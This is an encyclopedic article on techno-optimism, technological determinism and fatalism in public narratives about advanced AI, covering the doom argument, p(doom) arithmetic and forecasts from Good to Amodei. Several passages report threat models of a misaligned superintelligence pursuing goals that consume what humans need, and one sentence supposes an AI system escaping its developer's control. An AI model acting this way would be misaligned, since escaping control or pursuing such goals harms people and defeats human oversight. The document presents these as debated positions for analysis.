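# Techno-optimism, technological determinism and the belief that humanity is doomed in public narratives about advanced AI

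## What do techno-optimism, technological determinism and fatalism about AI mean?

Techno-optimism, technological determinism and fatalism are beliefs that often appear together in public discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Techno-optimism is the view that technology does far more good than harm, or that people can make it do so. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. Fatalism is the belief that nothing a person or group does can change the outcome.

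AI became an urgent topic for whole societies almost overnight after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 (Rehak, 2025, *AI Narrative Breakdown*). Executives, researchers, politicians and campaigners have argued since then about where the technology leads. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some expect it to cure diseases and end drudgery, and others expect it to kill everyone. Many on both sides also make what can be called the inevitability claim, that somebody will build AI more capable than humans whatever people or governments choose. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist describes the general form of this belief, which is that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them and the best anyone can do is harness them. The ethicist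 thinks the argument is exaggerated and oversimplified in the case of AI.

A person can hold one of the three beliefs without the others. An optimist may think that AI would do enormous good but fear that regulators will stifle it, which is optimism without determinism. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul saw modern technology as a force of domination, so he was close to determinism and far from optimism, but he rejected the label of fatalist. Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, quotes his reply that humans are determined but can overcome necessity, and that doing so is freedom. Fatalism can also exist without determinism. Someone may believe that a treaty would stop AI but that no government they can influence will ever sign one. That person thinks the future depends on human choices, but not on their own. Psychologists would say that such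 a person lacks efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one, or one's group, can take it.

The one exception to this independence is determinism so strict that human choice plays no part in how technology develops. Fatalism about technology follows from that view, but few people hold it.

### Kinds of technological determinism

Writers use the term "technological determinism" for a claim about where technology comes from, what it does, or both. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval, uses it for both the claim that technology follows an internal logic of efficiency and the claim that it acts on society from outside. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, mention only the effects, defining determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society. The social scientist danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic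 Thinking*, reduces it to "if x, then y", meaning that if we do a certain thing, a certain outcome is inevitable. This definition leaves open whether "x" will happen, so it doesn't include the claim that advanced AI itself is inevitable. A person can be sure that advanced AI would destroy most office jobs and still think that society is free not to build it.

Scholars also distinguish hard technological determinism from soft. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, borrow a definition from the philosopher David Gunkel. On the hard view, technology is "the sufficient or necessary condition" for social change, and on the soft view it is a key factor that may make change easier. The hard definition is loose, because a sufficient technology produces the change whatever else happens, while people who have a merely necessary one can still decline the change.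 Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws the distinction differently, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the strong form, technology follows its own logic and determines social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has the larger role. A hard determinist about AI would say that no law or treaty could prevent superintelligence. A soft determinist would say that commercial and military competition makes prevention very difficult, but that a sufficiently determined government might still achieve it.

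Two finer typologies are in common use. The political scientist Bruce Bimber proposed one in 1994, in an essay for the collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, and distinguished three senses:

- **Normative.** People let efficiency and technical performance replace ethical and political judgement, and so hand over the direction of society. An AI example would be: "A more capable model is a better model, so we should release it." *Position* (2025), a paper calling for AI research that starts from practical applications, warns of this habit among researchers, who may assume that their work is desirable in itself and treat technical possibilities as ends.
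- **Nomological.** The laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, and human wishes make no difference to it. ("Once computing power is cheap enough, superintelligence follows, whoever is in office.")
- **Unintended consequences.** Technology has effects that nobody meant and nobody could foresee, so even well-meaning people cannot control it. ("Nobody building these systems can know what they will do to democracy.")

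Bimber thought that only the nomological sense counted as technological determinism. The normative sense rests on attitudes, which people can change, and an effect that nobody foresaw need not have been fixed in advance. By this strict standard, much of the talk about inevitable AI is not determinism. People who say that AI cannot be stopped often cite profit, competition or rivalry between states, which are facts about people and institutions that the laws of physics do not determine.

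In her chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, sorts determinism into four types by what people use it for. Managers and officials use *justificatory* determinism to defend their decisions. *Descriptive* determinism is the factual thesis that technology develops apart from social forces and causes social change. An example is "AI emptied the newsrooms", which leaves out the owners who dismissed the journalists. Scholars mostly identify this type in other people's writing in order to reject it. *Methodological* determinism is a way of doing research in which scholars begin with the technology that a society or an organisation has and trace what follows, without assuming that technology explains everything. A researcher might say, "Start with what the language model can do, then look at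 what changes in the law firm." *Normative* determinism, close to Bimber's sense of the same name, is the view that technology has grown too large and complex for political control, as in "AI now runs through so many systems that no parliament can govern it."

The justificatory type bears most directly on public narratives. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told a United States Senate hearing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes him and reports that industry witnesses frequently described AI development as unavoidable. From this they argued that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable, though if such laws could not work, there would be little need to argue that they would also be harmful. The practice is older than the present AI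 boom. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, observed leaders of high-tech companies invoking the "inevitability" of technology in public accounts of where their organisations were going. Wyatt objected that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use", in a passage that appears in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019).

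Tudge and Schmitt write that researchers in science and technology studies have "conclusively rejected" determinism. It remains common outside that field. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary revives a complaint that the political theorist Langdon Winner made some 25 years ago. Winner wrote that scholars had hardly noticed how far their theories were from the visions of runaway technology that most people share. The scholars rejected a general theory of history, which leaves open whether a particular technology can be stopped at a particular moment.

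### Good or bad, avoidable or unavoidable

None of these kinds of determinism includes a value judgement. As boyd points out, saying that social media will connect the world is just as deterministic as saying that it will destroy democracy. She adds that people mainly call enthusiasts determinists, while they dismiss critics as ignorant of technology. Whether an outcome is good and whether anyone can avoid it are therefore separate questions, and public figures have given all four combinations of answers.

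Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and he predicted very large gains in the quality of life. The investor Marc Andreessen was at least as hopeful in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but his warning that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" makes sense only if deceleration is possible. The United States senator Bernie Sanders took a gloomier view in an October 2025 video titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Zachary reports in Technology and Society that Sanders feared the loss of perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years but insisted that a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health care could prevent the worst. In 2025 Krook, a writer on AI risk whom Jedlička discusses, saw no way to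 avoid a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, until AI systems control society and nobody challenges them.

| | People can still avoid the outcome | Nobody can avoid the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Andreessen: AI will save lives unless we slow it down | Altman: the point of no return is behind us, and great gains lie ahead |
| **Bad outcome** | Sanders: AI will destroy millions of jobs unless we change work, taxes and health care | Krook: human autonomy will decline irrevocably |

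Real people fit such a table imperfectly. Altman also writes that developers have to solve serious safety problems, so he expects a good outcome but does not guarantee it. Zachary objects that Sanders describes AI as an outside force, almost an alien species, to which Americans can only adapt. On this reading, Sanders takes the arrival of the technology for granted and treats only the damage as avoidable. If the columns were based on whether anyone can avoid the technology itself, he would be further to the right in the table.

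### The argument for doom and its two premises

The belief that humanity is doomed by AI combines a claim about arrival with a claim about consequences. Set out in full, the argument is short:

1. *The inevitability premise:* somebody will build AI more capable than humans, whatever anyone does.
2. *The lethality premise:* if anybody builds it, humanity is lost.
3. *Conclusion:* humanity is lost, whatever anyone does.

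The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The inevitability premise implies that somebody will build the AI whatever we do, whether that is a worldwide treaty, a huge programme of safety research or nothing at all. The lethality premise implies that humanity is then lost, so no course of action helps. This reasoning works only if the lethality premise covers every way of building such an AI. The claim "If anybody builds it with today's methods, humanity is lost" is weaker, and it allows that better methods could save us.

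Rejecting either premise removes this reason for thinking that humanity is doomed, but does not prove that humanity will survive. Those who reject the lethality premise may expect superintelligence to come soon and still see a point in making it safe. Those who reject only the inevitability premise still believe in conditional doom, the view that we will die if we build superintelligence. Unconditional doom is the belief that we will die whatever we do. News coverage tends to call people who hold either view "doomers", although the two views lead to opposite recommendations. Many people who firmly hold the lethality premise reject the inevitability premise. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the conditional view in its title. Both call for an international halt, which they would have no reason to do if they thought a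 halt was impossible.

People can start treating a conditional claim as unconditional without noticing. Jedlička's example is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity, the point beyond which humans can no longer control their progress. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so in the model no one passes a law, goes on strike or switches anything off. A reader who takes the result as a forecast ignores this assumption. Jedlička similarly criticises two scenarios of gradual harm from AI, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, for including feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as descriptions of how events might unfold, but Kulveit and colleagues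 also propose countermeasures, so it would be wrong to call them fatalists.

The inevitability premise is also a prediction about what people will do, and people may act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton's standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which Jedlička repeats, is a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, a company that is certain its rivals will build superintelligence has a reason to build it first.

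### What a single p(doom) leaves out

Many participants in the debate state their fears as a number called p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2025 that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". The statement is vague about what would count as "really, really badly", and it does not separate the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI from the chance of disaster if somebody does.

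Suppose that the catastrophe can happen only if somebody builds superhuman AI. Then

p(doom) = P(somebody builds it) × P(catastrophe, if somebody builds it).

To illustrate with invented figures, if the chance that advanced AI is built is 0.9 and the chance of catastrophe once it is built is 0.2, p(doom) is their product, 0.18. If governments agree on restraint and the chance of building it falls to 0.5, p(doom) falls to 0.10, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

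| Course of action | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Restraint | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Safety research that halves the danger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Restraint that leaves the field to careless developers | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The serious disagreement over restraint is about the bottom row. Opponents of a pause often argue that only careful developers would stop. If that made the technology 1.8 times as dangerous, restraint would have no benefit. Supporters reply that a delay gives safety researchers time to lower the danger, which would make restraint better than it appears in the second row.

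Two people can also arrive at the same probability of doom, 0.18, for different reasons. One thinks that superhuman AI is nearly certain to come and fairly safe (0.9 × 0.2), while the other thinks that it is unlikely to come but nearly always fatal (0.2 × 0.9). A fatalist is someone whose estimate, however high or low it is, stays the same under every course of action they can imagine. Someone who puts the probability at 0.9 but believes that a treaty would lower it to 0.3 has more reason to act than someone who thinks it will be 0.05 whatever anyone does. Considering how actions change the probability is close to the way of thinking that boyd recommends in place of determinism. She writes that a bridge or a course of chemotherapy does not determine the future of a city or a patient, but makes some futures more likely and others less likely.

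### Frames and imaginaries

Research on how such beliefs reach the public relies on two further concepts. The first is the frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and leaves out others. If an AI system passes a medical exam, a journalist can present this as hope for patients who have no doctor, as a threat to doctors' jobs, or as a gain in the competition with China, and each version may be accurate. Because a frame is a property of a particular message, researchers can test its effect by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

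A sociotechnical imaginary is larger and longer-lived. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who introduced the term in 2009, defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the idea to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can. It draws three features from the definition. First, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, so it is more than a forecast. Second, it exists through repeated public acts by institutions, such as a chief executive's company-backed speech. Third, people who share it come to see one possible future as the natural one, more because the story leaves no room for alternatives than because anyone has argued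 for it.

Other scholars also use the word "imaginary" for feared futures. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three imaginaries of AI: one centred on existential risk, one on acceleration, and one shared by critical scholars of technology. According to the paper, all three present the path of AI as predetermined, and each narrows the choice of policies. People worried about existential risk press for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. "Predetermined" seems too strong for the existential-risk camp, since people who demand centralised control must believe it could change the outcome. The word fits the critics who have given up on reform much better, and they are fatalists whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

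Imaginaries are harder to test than frames because researchers cannot assign countries to different imaginaries. Scholars instead read speeches, hearings and strategy papers and record, among other things, whether a text allows for human choice. Rehak argues that narratives about AI affect how people design, use and regulate it. That is plausible, but a close reading of documents can establish only what their writers told the public. Researchers need surveys, experiments and records of decisions to learn whether anyone believed the writers or acted differently as a result.

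## Where did the idea that a superior AI is bound to arrive come from?

The claim that superhuman AI is certain to arrive grew out of forecasts based on trends, first in energy and later in computing. A trend only describes what has happened so far, so writers who call the outcome certain have to explain why the trend cannot stop. That explanation has changed several times.

The American historian Henry Adams offered an early version of this idea before electronic computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended the law to human thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

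### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then advance explosively. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

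Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reduced the idea to a short argument. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good was this certain only about what would follow once the machine existed. He thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century. He also argued that human survival depended on building it early, which implies that people might fail to do so. The explosion itself also depends on the assumption that each new machine can design a better one.

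### From computer prices to a law of history

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) tied the arrival date of human-level AI to the price of computing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS. He then extended a curve of computing power per dollar since 1900 and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. He expected intelligence to follow because AI programs had tended to improve whenever researchers got faster hardware.

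Moravec compared this progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction on the peaks. A flood rises without anyone deciding that it should, but Moravec's own history of the field shows how much people's decisions mattered. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, yet the power available to AI programs hardly changed, mainly because research groups could not afford better machines.

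In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) added human rivalry as a reason to expect a superior AI. He used the hardware trend to predict greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, an event he called the Singularity. He allowed that it might prove technically impossible, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets someone else get it first. The only prohibitions he mentions in support of this argument come from fiction.

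The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked for a law behind the trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he says that any one method of computing follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Another method then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits did from single transistors. The conclusion that progress must continue depends on the assumption that there will always be a next method. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he presents the Singularity as inevitable on the basis of this law.

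Kurzweil also supplies a mathematical model. Computing power per dollar (V) depends on accumulated knowledge, and knowledge grows with the total computing that people pay for, which is V multiplied by spending (N). In simplified form,

growth of V per year = k × N × V,

where k is a constant. If N stays the same, V grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially too, so V grows faster still. But if N falls to zero, V stops growing. Spending is a human decision, and a model that takes ever-rising spending for granted cannot show that people have no choice about it.

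### Surveys and scaling laws

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but he trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, for only about another fifteen years. Chipmakers also planned by that law, which helped to make it true. Beyond that period, he wrote, studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen "given that people want it to happen". His influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of experts instead of extrapolating trends, and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, an estimate that readers can easily remember as a fixed date.

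Since 2020 forecasters have had curves that measure AI systems themselves. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. For an amount of computing C, the error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. To conclude from this curve that superintelligence is inevitable, one must also assume that better prediction will keep producing new abilities and that somebody will keep paying for more computing power, since the scaling law predicts only the results of that spending and not whether it will happen.

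### What *Making AI Inevitable* found

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, studied this tradition by reading forecasts from Adams to *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, along with replies by philosophers, complexity researchers and economists. Their study is interpretive, so it does not measure how many people hold each view. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists regard the change as certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely.

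Critics also object to the assumption that a rising curve will rise for ever. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for endless growth. The two are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose that one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, and after ten they are at 1,024 and 506. Predicted ceilings can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve that had internet use levelling off at about 72%, and the American figure has since passed 90%.

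Some writers also fit all of history to a single pattern. Kurzweil's curve begins with the Big Bang, and he calls the Singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini object that a model on this scale assumes what it is supposed to explain, because wars, crises and inventions have to fit the curve whatever their causes. They make a related criticism of Suleyman, who sometimes explains progress by demand, costs and incentives and sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself. The second explanation leaves out people's ability to change those incentives.

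They are also suspicious of the surveys behind Bostrom's book. In one survey, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who already expected advanced AI were probably more likely to attend and to answer, so the expert opinion it reported may have reflected the Singularity writers' assumptions.

As an alternative, Fisher and Severini describe progress as a contest between innovations and the bottlenecks that delay them. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, growth stagnates. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace. AI that does research could supply the extra effort, but whether it can do so fast enough is disputed.

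Fisher and Severini conclude that a strong transformationalist must be certain of three things: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that historical patterns hold over the long term, and that exponential progress will continue. If the three are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each should be only 73% sure of them all. This is a good argument against certainty, though 73% would still be alarming. They add that if AI more capable than humans does become inevitable, it will be largely because powerful competitors believed it was inevitable and raced to be first.

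### Earlier claims of inevitability

People have described other technologies as inevitable too. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) collected examples from the first internet boom. The economist Lester Thurow called technological change a "tectonic force", and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine announced twelve "laws" of the digital era. A Forbes report on electronic tracking warned of an Orwellian state, then advised readers to "let the chips fall where they may". The article argued that technologies result from choices. It gave the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of gas because of the electricity industry's past influence over consumers. This example shows that people can choose between designs, but not that they could have done without refrigerators.

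Nuclear power is a better test because its growth trend did not continue. In the early 1970s the United States Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104 that year. The technology worked, but costs, slower growth in demand and public opposition stopped the expansion.

Automation spread through factories and offices as predicted, but the permanent mass unemployment that many writers expected did not follow. Good's 1962 essay appeared beside one by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who thought unemployment so pressing that he proposed paying the unemployed more than most workers earned. Such cases show that a forecast can be right about a technology's spread but wrong about its effects.

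### Ruin followed by paradise

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writing about AI repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In this pattern, the present world is full of suffering and must pass away, and then a perfect world arrives in which the saved receive new bodies. In the AI version, evolution or technology takes the role of God. Moravec's writing fits this pattern well. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* that Moravec believes robots will make humans extinct in their present form and that this is the best thing we could hope for. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec borrows from the Sermon on the Mount when he writes that "meek humans would inherit the earth" while machines spread through the rest of the universe.

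Predictions of plain extinction fit the religious pattern less well, since no paradise follows. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* therefore separates them from religious movements and dates their popularity to the years after the First World War. One of its examples closely resembles the present argument for doom. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said it was impossible to abolish flying, because mankind had never gone "back on a new invention", though he allowed that a younger generation might decide to give it up. He predicted that air war would wipe out European civilisation. Aircraft stayed, as he expected, and bombers burned many cities, but European civilisation survived.

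In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS says that this history counts against warnings about AI. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including fears of famine and overpopulation. A poor record is a reason to ask for good evidence, but Lewis infers too much from it. Survivors will always find that predictions of human extinction have failed, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. People also averted some lesser disasters by acting on warnings. Palladium credits cleaner air and rivers partly to the pollution controls that wealthy countries required in the 1970s. Lewis himself makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real threat that governments reduced by dismantling weapons.

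The religious comparison has a similar limit. It can help explain why the story appeals to people, and it is a reason to check whether people have let hope or dread stand in for missing evidence. But a forecast can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct, because whether machines will surpass humans depends on facts about machines and the people who build them.

### The forecasting record

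Forecasters who expected superhuman machines have often been too early, but several of their best-known dates have yet to pass.

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: machines that cause explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
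| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, as *Machines of Loving Grace* reports: AI that can do everything a human can | 2029 | Open |

People who dismissed such forecasts have also been wrong. Good recalled that most scientists had once denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. He expected computers to translate languages and write poetry even if machine intelligence had a ceiling, and they now do both. Moravec reports that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips could not shrink much further, and that progress then sped up.

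AI has also reached goals that once seemed remote. In 1996 an AI program proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and a year later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec took both as signs that his flood had reached the foothills. He placed social interaction among the highest peaks, and chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject.

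These successes weaken the objection to the inevitability premise that machines will never be able to do such things, but not the objection that people could decide not to build them. A correct forecast does not show that people had no choice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's computing power in about ten years. Nobody funded one, and he moved the date back. Proving that superior AI is unavoidable would require evidence of what happens when governments and companies seriously try to prevent it. Forecasts that came true while they were paying for faster progress are not evidence of that.

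## What do optimists, accelerationists and people who expect catastrophe tell the public now?

Nearly all the best-known writers in this debate want their readers to build AI faster, build safer kinds of technology, slow down, or stop. Few of them are therefore consistent fatalists, although several also describe AI as inevitable.

### The optimists

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, is the best-known statement of accelerationism, the position that AI development should go as fast as possible. *The Stories We Govern By* quotes his belief that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He says AI multiplies human intelligence and so speeds up everything else.

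He is less clear about whether anyone could prevent this. He invokes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but he defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward so that the law comes true, which a real law would not require. He also names enemies, among them the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and talk of existential risk, which he blames for demoralising society for sixty years. So he thinks progress can fail, and he wants regulators and critics to stop obstructing it.

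The manifesto's argument is weakest where it moves from the benefits of AI to the need for speed. Andreessen calls it a form of murder when people die waiting for cures that faster AI development would have found, but he leaves out the people whom hurried development might kill. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a one-year delay caused a million deaths because cures arrived late. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Andreessen argued in his earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that this risk is imaginary because a machine has no wishes of its own.

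Sam Altman is more certain than Andreessen that superintelligence is coming, but less certain that it will go well. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that it might be only "a few thousand days" away. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that mostly served the rich and that countries fought wars over. In *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that we had passed the event horizon, he said developers must first solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want in the long run. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. Although Altman treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled, his call for more chips and energy implies that the scale of AI, at least, depends on investment, which people can withhold.

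In *Techno-optimism: An Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He tests it against five objections: people disagree about what counts as good, they get used to improvements and end up no happier, growth may exhaust the planet, optimism may be wishful thinking, and technology may achieve little without good institutions. He concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible, but that a modest version may be defensible if it rests on human agency, meaning that people can make technology serve good ends if enough of them work at it together.

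Modest optimism gives people a reason to work for a good outcome, because it holds that the outcome depends on what they contribute. Someone who expects a good outcome regardless has no such reason. But modest optimism rules out very little. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one half could accept it, and so could someone who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence but has high hopes for other machines.

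### Between the camps

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen a month later in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually does great harm, but he thinks AI calls for special care because it could displace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He also denies that pursuing profit will lead developers to the right inventions. His alternative to e/acc, the online accelerationist movement, is "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. He wants developers to speed up work on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software.

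In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin also proposed building controls into industrial-scale AI hardware so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He therefore treats the order in which technologies arrive, and in an emergency their pace, as a choice. His scheme requires someone to know in advance which technologies favour defenders, which is often unclear. For example, software that finds security holes helps both the companies that patch them and the thieves who exploit them.

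The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and getting users to adopt them, and they expect adoption to be slow however fast invention goes. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the whole layout around them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism. They would rather governments build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, than restrict who may have AI.

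Invention has sped up since they wrote. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The theory of slow adoption may still hold, since hospitals and courts may take decades to change. But slow adoption mainly delays effects that depend on people using AI, such as unemployment. It gives little protection against a system that escapes its developer's control, which can happen before anyone has bought it.

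### Those who expect catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good performance in training does not determine what the system will pursue once it is far more capable, and that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have uses for the energy and matter that people need to live. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, made the same case in a 2025 text called *The Problem*, warning that keeping humans around "is unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to any problem the AI has.

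Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that people who reason this way mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text, and Amodei believes that later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a single new goal. He accepts the weaker claim that some of the strange behaviours developers keep finding in their models may turn out to be both persistent and destructive. The two sides disagree about how much people can learn about far more capable models by studying today's. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can learn very little, and that humanity would not get a second try.

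They urge a worldwide ban, with monitoring so strict that nobody could privately keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Yudkowsky sounded more hopeless in a post on April Fools' Day 2022, when he called survival unattainable and announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity". But he measured dignity by how much an action improved the odds of survival, so he still considered some actions better than others.

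### How Amodei changed his position

Dario Amodei called AI unstoppable in January 2026, and in September he asked the world to slow it down. The January essay, 38 pages long according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". It is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies. He thought it could be one or two years away. He considered the ordeal inevitable but thought its outcome was still open, and that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

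He was much less open about the pace. The idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable", and he gave four reasons:

1. The recipe is simple, and powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.
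4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the prize is enormous and no mechanism exists to enforce an agreement.

Only the first reason is about technology. The rest are predictions about companies and governments, which is what the first section called soft determinism. Amodei nevertheless drew a conclusion that sounds like the hard kind. He wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or even from when it learned to control fire. (The founders of the start-up Mechanize argue similarly that the future of AI is "already written".)

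He allowed one exception, a "slight moderation" of the pace. Democracies would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian countries for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

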